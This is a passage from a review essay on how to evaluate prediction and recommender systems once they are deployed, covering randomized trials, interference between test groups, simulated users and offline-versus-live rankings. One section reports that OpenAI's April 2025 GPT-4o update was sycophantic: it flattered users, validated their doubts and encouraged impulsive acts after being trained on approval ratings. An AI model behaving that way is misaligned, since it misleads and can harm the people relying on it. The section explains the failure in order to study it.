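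There is also evidence that careful predictions are mostly right. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Single signs were sometimes misleading. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had an unfavourable result on a test of eye reflexes. But no patient with two or more unfavourable signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Only 33 patients did well, so the true error rate could be as high as about one in ten, even though the study found no errors among them. The study weakens the suspicion that these predictions come true mainly because doctors act on them. It is less reassuring about a new test that researchers score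 on ordinary hospital records.

### Perdomo's result on social predictions

Accuracy after deployment may not indicate a good system, because it is not very hard to achieve. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, in many cases with about as much data and computation as if nobody reacted to the predictions. Unlike the 1954 proofs, Perdomo's allows sudden jumps in how people respond. It assumes that outcomes stay within a fixed range, and that predictions affect people's outcomes but not the characteristics used to make the predictions.

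Accuracy here means multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration in which predictions match outcomes on average within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Formally,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every test } c \text{ in a chosen collection}$$

where *x* is a person's characteristics, *p* the prediction and *y* the outcome. A test *c* might pick out women under 30 whose predictions were near 40%, and the inequality then limits the average error for them. The forecaster makes predictions one at a time, sees each outcome, and chooses the next prediction so that errors on similar cases cannot build up. The final predictor picks at random among the rules used along the way. For many common collections of tests, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outcomes seen.

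Perdomo says such predictions are often undesirable because they can be well calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In his example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who picks randomly between 50% and very slightly more will pass every test that varies smoothly with the forecast. But these forecasts have a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01 by making the outcome almost certain.

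Perdomo's example is about predictive error, but it also shows how little accuracy reveals about whether people are better off. Suppose the event is the failure of a bank whose depositors react to the forecast. If the forecast is 0%, the bank fails 1% of the time, and if it is 100%, the bank fails 99% of the time. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so a forecaster who cares only about that error has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. Perdomo notes that the loss can instead reward a particular outcome, but someone then has to choose that outcome.

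### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

An institution with limited resources can use a model to find the people who will do worst without help, or the people to whom help will make the most difference. Liu and colleagues point out that these are different targets. Someone's expected benefit is

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid x\big]$$

where *Y*(1) is the outcome with help, *Y*(0) is the outcome without it, and higher values are better. A risk model deals at most with *Y*(0). In the radiotherapy example, the benefit is 0.30 for fast tumours and zero for slow ones. Treating only the fast tumours would have kept all 100 survivors and spared half the patients the side effects.

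The centre could not have learned this from its own records, because it had treated everyone. It needed outside medical knowledge or a trial. More often, the records mix treated and untreated people. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) reports that most clinical prediction models come from data in which some patients had already received the treatment that the model is supposed to help doctors decide on. A low predicted risk may then mean that the treatment works, and in that case a doctor who withholds treatment because of it will do harm.

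Liu and colleagues accept that an institution can have good reasons to choose by risk. Many people think the neediest should come first even if others would gain more, and they ask institutions to make that choice openly. How much benefit is lost by choosing this way depends on how closely risk and benefit are correlated, and on the action taken. American courts use the same prediction, that a defendant will miss a court date, to decide on both detention and supervised release. Supervised release can mean counselling in one place and electronic monitoring in another. Closer monitoring can lead to more recorded violations of the release conditions, so supervision intended to help might make the outcome worse.

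### What people do and what they want

An action that improves the recorded outcome may still not be what the person wants. Recommender companies usually infer what people want from what they do, but people also act from habit or impulse, or because they have little choice. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, spending on Black patients' care was low because they had poorer access to care, not because they wanted less of it.

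Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommender to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They model a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one thoughtful. After each item in a feed, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the thoughtful self can decide. If the user finds the feed worth visiting, the average number of items per visit is

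$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-q}}_{\text{wanted}}+\underbrace{\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{unwanted}}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that each item a reader wants is worth 0.5 more to her than what she would otherwise have done, and each item she doesn't want is worth 1 less.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Net benefit to reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
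| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More compulsive | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The company sees only the number of items per visit, which rises from 10 to 14 whether the feed has become more interesting or more compulsive. A live A/B test that measured the length of visits would not distinguish the two either. With the last feed, the reader's thoughtful self foresees that a visit will leave her worse off, so she stops coming. This is how the model explains why some of a site's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

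Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misunderstanding them rather than from greed. They also stipulate that the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones, which a user who enjoys an aimless evening might dispute. They cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier, but these results are only consistent with the model and do not test it.

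### When the system changes what people want

Both of the reader's selves in this model have fixed tastes, but Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, use a model of recommendation in which a person's interests at each step depend partly on what the system recommended before. This raises the ethical question of which tastes to use as the standard.

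Suppose a reader rates science articles 8 out of 10 and transfer rumours 5. After a year in which her page shows mostly rumours, she rates rumours 7 and science 4. The page is now worse by her original tastes, because it gives her articles she rated 5 in place of ones she rated 8. But it suits her present tastes well, and she would say so in a satisfaction survey. The prediction that she would click on rumours has also become more accurate. Yet a person's original tastes can't always be the standard either, because then nobody could benefit from a music teacher who taught them to enjoy something new.

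One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether she understood and accepted the change, and how easily she could undo it. Rakova and Chowdhury propose a measure related to the second question, called barrier-to-exit, which is how much effort a person must make before the system detects that their preferences have changed. A low barrier lets people change direction, though the system may still have influenced their tastes. Rakova and Chowdhury are particularly concerned about people whose lives have changed. They cite a survey of 283 transgender people who transitioned while using Facebook and found that some of their old data made it harder to leave a past identity behind.

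### Layered evaluation

Researchers who work on adaptive software can separate some of these questions with a method called layered evaluation. In its simplest form, testers score what the system infers about a user separately from the adaptation it chooses in response. More detailed versions also test how the system collects its data and how it presents the adaptation to the user.

A maths program might give easier exercises to pupils it classifies as weak at fractions, and a trial might find that these pupils gain nothing on average. Perhaps only half of them were weak, and the easier exercises raised the weak pupils' marks by six and lowered the others' by six. Or perhaps all of them were weak and the easier exercises didn't help. The trial result is the same in both cases, but the program needs more accurate classification in the first and better exercises in the second.

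The testers could check the inference by giving every pupil a separate fractions test and comparing the results with the program's judgements. They could check the decision by randomly assigning the pupils who did poorly on that test to either easier or ordinary exercises. At the radiotherapy centre, the same two checks would have shown that the survival prediction was accurate but that the decision to stop treating fast-growing tumours was wrong.

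The layers can also affect each other. Easier exercises might help the pupils who are correctly identified but discourage so many others that the whole program does harm, so the complete system still needs testing. A decision can also do well when judged by marks even though pupils dislike it, so testers who want to know pupils' preferences have to measure those too.

### Two replies

Defenders of behavioural data can reply that what people do is better evidence than what they say, because watching a documentary takes an evening, while saying in a survey that one would like to watch it takes almost no effort. Few users answer surveys, and those who do may be unusual. A company that overrides its users' clicks is also deciding for them which of their wishes are real. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that behaviour is a reasonable guide where impulse plays no role, and that content with an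 impulsive appeal does not always leave people worse off.

This reply shows that stated wishes are unreliable, but not that clicks are sufficient evidence. In the feed example, visits of the same length had benefits of 7 and 1. Asking a sample of readers whether they were glad they had visited could reveal the difference, even if many answers were careless. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest combining behavioural data with small amounts of other evidence.

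The other reply is that refusing to adapt is also a choice. A news app has to put something at the top of the page, and a hospital with too few beds has to turn someone away. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, which is usually to rely on fixed rules or staff judgement. A flawed model may be better than the system it would replace. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, the priority categories for housing vouchers reflected a loose mix of values, including old distinctions about who deserves help.

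This is a strong argument against rejecting a system merely because it can do harm. But it also means that evaluators must compare the system with the alternatives, which an accuracy score does not do. If the radiotherapy centre had to halve the number of patients it treated, it could have chosen them at random. Treating half of each group would leave 60 survivors with slow tumours and 25 with fast ones. The total of 85 is 15 more than with the model, and 15 fewer than if the centre had treated only the fast tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend making such comparisons by giving a model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors don't have it.

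## The view that systems must be tested in use, with real or simulated people

People who hold this view think an institution should rely on a system that acts on people only after a trial like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. If a trial would be too slow or too risky, some would test the system on programs that imitate its users.

### Deployment as an intervention

Liu and colleagues argue that an institution that adopts a predictive model is changing a policy, and should therefore evaluate the model like any other social programme, by comparing outcomes with and without it. Those outcomes depend on how staff use the model as well as on its accuracy. Even perfect predictions change nothing if staff ignore them, and in one large pilot caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested employment programmes for their clients. A weak model might still improve outcomes if it made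 staff more consistent.

An institution that already uses a model can compare outcomes before and after its introduction, but other things may have changed at the same time. Some American risk scores for defendants were introduced during wider reforms by prosecutors, so a later fall in the jail population may have had little to do with the scores. Where a cut-off decides who gets help, an evaluator can compare people just above it with people just below it, who are otherwise very similar. This comparison measures the effect of the help only for people near the cut-off. Liu and colleagues regard randomised trials as stronger evidence, though they accept that trials are expensive, often too small to detect modest effects, and sometimes unethical.

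### Randomising users

An A/B test estimates the average effect of switching to the new version as the difference between the two groups' average outcomes:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}=\bar Y_{\text{new}}-\bar Y_{\text{old}}$$

A month-long trial on the news app that compared showing science on every visit with showing sport on every visit could detect the fatigue that did not appear in the corrected log.

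The estimate is reliable only if one person's outcome does not depend on which version other people get. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, gives an old example from farming, in which rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot onto the untreated plot beside it. The untreated plot then grows better than it would have without the fertiliser, so the trial underestimates the fertiliser's effect.

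### Randomising whether a judge sees the score

In courts and hospitals, a person usually has to make the final decision, so evaluators randomise the information that person receives instead of the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program scored every arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a random draw determined whether the judge saw the scores. The judge then either released the person on a signed promise to return or required cash bail. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a related trial in Utah.

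This design partly solves the problem of selective labels. The judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who then fails to return, or requiring bail from someone who would have returned without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But the trial can still measure the change in total errors, as these invented results show:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without score | Judge with score |
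|---|---|---|
| Released and returned | 560 | 590 |
| Released and failed to return | 140 | 130 |
| Had to post bail | 300 | 280 |

The score prevented 10 mistaken releases and led to 30 more correct ones. Because the draw was random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would return if released, so 30 fewer people had to post bail unnecessarily. Total errors fell by 40 per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many errors the judge made in either group.

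The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if a judge told a defendant about the score. The trial also can't show exactly how an algorithm would do without a judge. In both groups, some people whom the algorithm would release had to post bail, and their outcomes on release are missing, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only a range for the algorithm's performance relative to the judge's.

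Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that showing a judge the score in only some cases can change how she uses it. In Dane County, a single judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. If, for example, she would follow it only after seeing it in more than 60% of her cases, the trial would find no effect, even though the score would change her decisions if the court provided it in every case.

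Raji and Liu propose randomising at two levels. Some judges would see the score in every case, some in half and some in none, so that evaluators could compare partial with full use. They support their argument with models of how judges might behave and a simulation based on the Dane County data, which show how the error could arise but not that it did. The original analysts had tested whether showing the score in one case affected decisions in later ones and found no sign that it did, but they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

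### Effects that change during a trial

People also respond differently to a tool once they are used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects, which an invented group of doctors can illustrate. In month six of a trial, the doctors' decisions are correct this often:

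| Doctor's situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the algorithm | 80% |
| Is using it for the first time | 88% |
| Has used it since month one | 84% |
| Used it until now and has just lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect is a loss of 4, perhaps because doctors have started accepting the algorithm's mistakes or ignoring its alerts. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 4 points, which is what a hospital would get from permanent use. The skilling effect is a loss of 3 points, meaning that doctors who lose the algorithm do worse than doctors who never had it.

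If a trial randomised patients, each doctor would constantly switch between using the algorithm and working without it. If this changed the doctors as much as full use does, the trial would compare 84% with 77% and show a gain of 7 points, almost twice the true gain. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the doctors instead. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it on different dates, so the trial includes doctors in all four situations. Dividing the doctors into two groups, with and without the algorithm, can estimate the global effect more precisely but cannot separate the other three effects.

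Companies have used staggered starts to study how people's response to advertisements changes with exposure. The news app could likewise start some readers on the new version in January and others in March, and compare the groups in March. Even this design can't detect changes that take longer than the trial, so a three-month trial would miss most of a shift in taste that takes two years.

### Randomising whole groups

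A trial that randomises individuals can give a badly wrong answer when they compete for the same help. Suppose a school has 100 pupils at risk of dropping out and enough tutors for 20 of them. A tutored pupil has an 80% chance of graduating, and an untutored one has a 60% chance. The school tests a warning system by flagging a random 50 of the pupils to teachers, who give all 20 tutoring places to flagged pupils. About 34 of the flagged pupils graduate, compared with 30 of the others, so the system seems to raise the graduation rate by 8 percentage points. But 20 pupils would have been tutored anyway, so about 64 of the 100 graduate with or without the warnings.

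Randomising whole schools would show that the warnings have no effect on the total. It would also capture the effect of overloaded staff, which small trials often miss. Liu and colleagues cite a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial, because its limited staff took longer to reach each patient as more joined.

Similar problems occur online. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which people influence those they are connected to, from competitive ones, in which a change for one seller affects its rivals. Evaluators can reduce both by assigning whole cities or circles of friends to the same version.

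The price is precision, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. If *N* people are in groups of size *m*, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between groups, the trial gives about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

people assigned separately. With 20 schools of 100 pupils each and a share of 5%, 2,000 pupils are worth about 336.

### Versions that learn from each other's data

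Even if users have no influence on one another, the algorithms in a trial may influence each other through shared data. Suppose the news app has only ever shown sport, and both versions in a trial start with a low estimate of science. Version A shows the topic with the better estimate on 90% of visits and the other topic on the remaining 10%. Version B always shows the topic with the better estimate. The true click rates are 20% for science and 10% for sport, and after a while the versions reach these click rates:

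| | Both learn from a shared log | Each learns from its own log |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 19% | 19% |
| Version B | 20% | 10% |

When A and B share a log, B learns about science from A's experiments and wins the trial. If the company then installs B everywhere because of such a trial, no system will be experimenting, and B will be slow to detect changes in taste or new topics.

Jeunen found a similar reversal in a simulation with 11 items, click rates from 5% to 15% and two million rounds. Methods that showed the item with the best record did very well with pooled data. The best method with separate data was Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often the more likely it is to be the best, and a method that sometimes picks at random rose from worst to second best. The set-up is much simpler than any real platform, as Jeunen acknowledges, and pooling may do little to distort a comparison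 between versions that experiment about equally. Companies still pool data because it is easy and gives each model more to learn from, and because they care more about improving the service than about measuring each change exactly.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. They want a trial to include the feedback loop between an algorithm and its own users, which is part of the algorithm's effect, but not the loop between rival algorithms. They compare three remedies:

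- The company can train each algorithm only on its own users' data. Both then learn from less data than they would after launch, and if the groups are unequal, the smaller one suffers more.
- It can also split the catalogue, so that each group of users sees different items. This separates the algorithms further but leaves each with fewer items to recommend.
- It can assign clusters of similar users to the same algorithm. This keeps the data and catalogue intact, but the estimates are less precise and some learning still leaks between clusters.

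They also found signs of the bias in a trial on a large commercial recommender. The trial promoted recently published content in a quarter of the assigned traffic, divided by country. People in the untreated countries also watched or read more new content if their past tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. Presumably the algorithm had learned in the treated countries which new items were appealing. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing countries before and during the trial.

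### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A well-run trial can still measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

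OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

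OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also used this kind of rating as a measure in its A/B tests. The tests may therefore have partly rewarded the behaviour that training had encouraged, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

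This is one company's account of its own mistake, without published figures from the trial, but it is still a strong counterexample to the idea that a live trial can settle whether a system is good for people. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. These measures could help, but only if the company knows what to look for or listens to testers who can't yet quantify what bothers them.

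### The case for simulated users

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and reacts to a system's outputs during a test. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define it as a rule for choosing the next action:

$$\pi:(T,U,S,H)\rightarrow A$$

A user simulator predicts a user's next action from the user's task, what the builder knows about the user, the system, and the history of their interaction so far. Balog and Zhai point out that an ordinary offline test already contains a naive simulated user. In a recommender's hold-out test, for example, this user wants the hidden item and never reacts to anything else on the page. Researchers who build a simulator have to state such assumptions and can then change them.

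Unlike a field trial, a simulation can be repeated exactly and exposes nobody to a bad system. In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) prefer simulation to both of the usual offline approaches, because they think accuracy on hidden items is too weakly related to live results and inverse propensity weighting is too noisy for large catalogues. They admit that simulated behaviour will differ from real behaviour, but a simulator can respond to recommendations that the old system never made.

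### A closed-loop test, step by step

A test is closed-loop if the system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Brennan and colleagues built one to study symbiosis bias, with 100 simulated users, 1,000 items and 100 periods. Ten numbers describe each user's tastes, and another ten describe each item. For the first ten periods the recommendations are random, which gives the algorithms something to learn from. Each later period then goes as follows:

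1. **The system acts.** The algorithm ranks the available items for each user. There are 110 of them in period 11, and ten more arrive every period.
2. **The simulated user responds.** The program works out how well each item matches the user's tastes and adds a bonus for a high ranking. The user takes the most attractive item they have not already had, or nothing if none is good enough.
3. **The record grows.** The program adds every user's choice to the data.
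4. **The model retrains.** The algorithm uses the larger record to update its estimates, for example of which users have similar tastes, and makes its next recommendations from them.

The score is how often users take an item. In a simulation, researchers can also rerun the test with a single algorithm serving everyone, which gives the true score that a trial is supposed to estimate. A real platform can't do this because it can't serve the same people in the same months under two systems. Using this comparison, Brennan and colleagues found that ordinary A/B tests with pooled data exaggerated an algorithm's score almost tenfold in the worst cases, and that all three remedies reduced the error in the estimated difference between algorithms.

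### Hand-built models and language-model personas

Brennan and colleagues wrote their users' choice rules by hand. A builder can instead fit a model to logs, or ask a language model to play a person from a written description. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, compare the three:

| Kind of simulated user | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built choice model | The builder can see why it acts and change one trait at a time | It has few possible actions and misses much of real behaviour |
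| Model fitted to logs | It can closely match recorded behaviour | It needs a lot of data, is hard to interpret and copies biases in the logs |
| Language-model persona | It can hold a conversation and handle new tasks | It may do things no user would, and is hard to give human limits such as fatigue |

A hand-built model can address a question like how quickly readers would have to tire of science before sport did better, but it can't test a shopping assistant that asks customers what they want. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Kaur, Dammu and colleagues, 2025) tested one with language-model personas based on profiles of Amazon customers. One persona was a graduate student interested in wellness products, and another was a retired man who preferred trusted brands. Each answered the assistant's questions, judged its suggestions and came back for a second session with a related need. The assistant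 could remember what a persona had said in the first session but apply it where it no longer fitted. A single-session test would have missed this error, though the study does not show how often it would happen with real customers.

### Old assumptions inside the simulator

The main objection is that a simulator fitted to old records brings back the assumptions it was meant to remove. If the news team fitted simulated readers to its original log, those readers would click on science stories 20% of the time no matter how often they saw them, and a closed-loop test would reproduce the estimate from inverse propensity weighting.

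The team could add fatigue by hand. If it assumes science's click rate settles at 8%, sport wins, and if it assumes 12%, science wins. The team can't tell from the log which is right, so its choice of setting determines the winner. The simulation is still useful if the team reports that science is better as long as its click rate stays above 10%. A small field trial can then measure that rate.

Aouali and colleagues answer the objection by separating two uses of simulators. The first is to check, much as programmers test software, whether a learning method can find a good policy in a world whose rules the researchers know. The simulated users need not closely resemble real ones for this. The second is to predict how real users will respond to particular recommendations and directly deploy whichever performs best. This requires an accurate simulator, and Aouali and colleagues call it probably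 too idealistic.

Balog and Zhai add that a simulator need not be perfect to rank systems correctly. Test collections for search engines lack many relevance judgements, but this seems to have little effect on which search engine scores best. This supports using imperfect simulators only if their errors affect all the systems about equally. For example, a simulator whose users never tire of repetition will favour the more repetitive system.

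### Checking simulators against people

Language-model personas have their own biases, even though they are not fitted to the tested system's logs. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) criticises earlier work for not basing its simulations on data from diverse real participants. Two studies from 2026 tested how much this matters, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service chatbot handles requests such as returning a purchase. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the chatbot has made the right changes to the shop's or airline's database.

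In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language-model simulators. The chatbot serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers offered more information at once and complained less when things went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

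More capable language models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Zhou and colleagues also instructed one model to act more like the people in their study. Some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The benchmark's scoring rule also matched people's judgments poorly. People judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. So even a perfect simulated customer would not have made the benchmark a good measure of satisfaction. The human data are also limited, because the participants were playing a role and had no money or travel plans at stake.

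Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the same chatbot's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which language model played the customer. They then chose 18 tasks on which the chatbot's success rates with simulated customers were evenly spread from 0% to 100%, so its average was 50%. With American participants, its average was 45%. The two averages were close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On the tasks where the chatbot had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, the rate with people fell to 39%.

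Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues picked those tasks because all five simulated runs of each had failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%. The chatbot averaged 68% over all the shopping tasks, so luck alone would tend to move the result up from 60%.

Testing only on simulated customers would also have hidden that the chatbot worked less well for some groups of people. It succeeded on 51% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39% for Black speakers of African American English. The simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second.

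Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for comparing many systems quickly. They suggest that researchers then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every area, and report whether the systems' ranking stays the same. Researchers who use human conversations to improve a simulator should test it on different conversations.

These checks cover single conversations, so they can't show whether a simulated reader tires of science at the same rate as a real one, or whether a simulated customer comes to rely on a chatbot over several months. To test that, researchers would have to see whether a simulator can predict the result of a long field trial that its builders did not use. Aouali and colleagues propose a related comparison, which uses simulators and ordinary offline metrics separately to select candidate systems, then runs A/B tests to see which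 method selected better. A company that has kept its old models and past A/B test results could start on this without running a new trial.

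## Do rankings from historical data hold after deployment?

Researchers can test whether rankings hold by scoring the same systems on historical data and again after deployment, then comparing the two rankings. Few have published such comparisons, and the results range from close agreement to complete reversal.

### Early comparisons of recommenders

The first comparisons of offline and online results, now mainly of historical interest, were discouraging. Beel and colleagues (2013), in *a comparative analysis of offline and online evaluations*, tested several ways of recommending research papers and found that the two kinds of results often contradicted each other. Rossetti and colleagues (2016) ran both tests on the same participants and found that the offline ranking still clearly contradicted the online one, which ruled out the explanation that the results differed because the tests involved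 different people.

Rehorek, Biza and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems*, traced one such contradiction to the logged data. They ran three algorithms on a small share of the "watch next" recommendations at Showmax, a film service. One algorithm, which looks for users with similar viewing habits, was almost identical to the system Showmax already used. The other two look for similar films, one by comparing descriptions and the other by comparing ratings. For the offline test, they used the replay method, which counts only the logged recommendations that match the algorithm's choice, even though Showmax had not chosen those recommendations at random.

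| Algorithm | Live click rate | Replay estimate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 6.21% | 1.26% | 0.029 |
| Similar descriptions | 5.46% | 5.16% | 0.022 |
| Similar ratings | 3.84% | 3.69% | 0.022 |

The algorithm that performed best in live use ranked last in offline evaluation. Rehorek and colleagues explain that an algorithm unlike the production system agrees with it mostly on safe recommendations, which people often accept, and this raises the algorithm's offline estimate. A near copy of the production system also agrees with it on risky recommendations, so its estimate isn't raised in the same way.

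Their corrected score takes all recommendations that the algorithm matched or the user clicked, and calculates the fraction that were both matched and clicked. It ranks the live winner first, but this is weak evidence for the correction because the score rewards similarity to the production system, and the winner was nearly a copy of that system. Rehorek and colleagues acknowledge that a good algorithm with very different recommendations could get an unfairly low score.

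Booking.com, the travel site, reported a broader mismatch, in which a better offline score did not necessarily improve business measures such as the booking rate. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduces a chart from the company's paper that compares new models with ones that had already proved their value in randomised trials. One suggested reason for the mismatch is that people do not always like very accurate predictions. Another is that a model trained to win clicks may learn to entice people to click on things they do not want.

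### A simulation in which the rankings mostly agreed

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by running eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In one environment, 1,000 simulated users rate 1,700 items. Users come to like a topic more as they see more of it, but rate its items lower if they have seen it too often recently. The group tuned and scored each recommender on 100,000 initial ratings. Each recommender then made recommendations and retrained on the responses until the simulation had produced 200,000 ratings.

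In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores tended to recommend items that users rated more highly. Among the top-scoring recommenders, though, a large improvement in the offline score brought only a small improvement in ratings.

There were also some exceptions. A recommender that showed everyone the most popular items scored about the same offline as random guessing, but did much better once users could react, because it pushed their tastes towards a few topics, which then became popular. When Krauth and colleagues switched off the changes in taste, it did no better than random guessing. Another recommender, AutoRec, was barely better than random at first, but caught up with the best ones after learning from responses to its own recommendations.

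Several differences in design could explain why Krauth and colleagues found agreement where Rossetti and colleagues found contradiction:

- **How the records arose.** Krauth and colleagues drew their initial ratings at random from all combinations of users and items, which removed the bias that an earlier recommender or people's own choices would introduce. In ordinary records, people have mostly rated things they chose to try.
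- **What the tests measured.** In the simulation, both tests concerned the same rating. With real people, an offline test rewards an algorithm for finding items they already know, although a good recommendation may be something new to them.
- **Which systems competed.** The eleven recommenders included random guessing and an "oracle" that knew the users' true ratings. It is easier to rank such a wide range correctly than a few good algorithms with similar scores.
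- **Who reacted.** The simulated users followed fairly simple rules.

These differences make the two results compatible. The simulation suggests that feedback of the kind it included need not change a ranking if the records are unbiased. It does not show that rankings from ordinary records hold after deployment, and Krauth and colleagues say that success in a simulation does not guarantee success in the real world. They also found that the ranking depended on the amount of data. A method that was among the best with 100,000 initial ratings fell behind a close rival when both started with 1,000.

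### Companies that report agreement

The German online shop OTTO provides one of the clearest cases of offline scores holding in live use. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained a single recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They scored five settings of this balance on later records, then randomly assigned a fifth of the shop's users to each. The two-week trial covered about 26.5 million recommendations.

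Wilm and Normann's main offline measure was recall, the share of clicked items that the model had ranked in its top 20. A 1% increase in recall was associated with a 0.9% increase in the live click rate and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. The offline ranking therefore held for clicks but was reversed for purchases per click. To predict units sold, they multiplied recall by a second offline measure, the share of those top-20 clicks that ended in an order. The five versions were one model with different settings, so the same relationship might not hold between models of different kinds.

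Two companies have more recently also reported agreement between offline and live results. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a system that ranks shops and restaurants in a delivery app. Offline gains from earlier systems had consistently carried over to live use, and the first version of the new system raised first-time orders from a store by 5.5% and the overall order rate by 0.16%. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) found that improvements in an offline relevance score correlated with higher live click and purchase rates, though more weakly for systems that relied on people's past engagement.

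Results like these support using offline tests as a filter, but they are weaker evidence that whole rankings hold after deployment. Systems that did badly offline seldom get a live test, so nobody learns whether a rejected one would have done better. Researchers may also be less keen to publish their failures than their successes.

### Coding assistants

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models inside a code editor. Developers saw two models' suggestions for finishing their code and voted by accepting one. The study collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people and compared the resulting ranking with those from fixed coding benchmarks. The rank correlation, on the same scale as Kendall's tau, was 0.1 or less for most benchmarks, but 0.62 for the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers.

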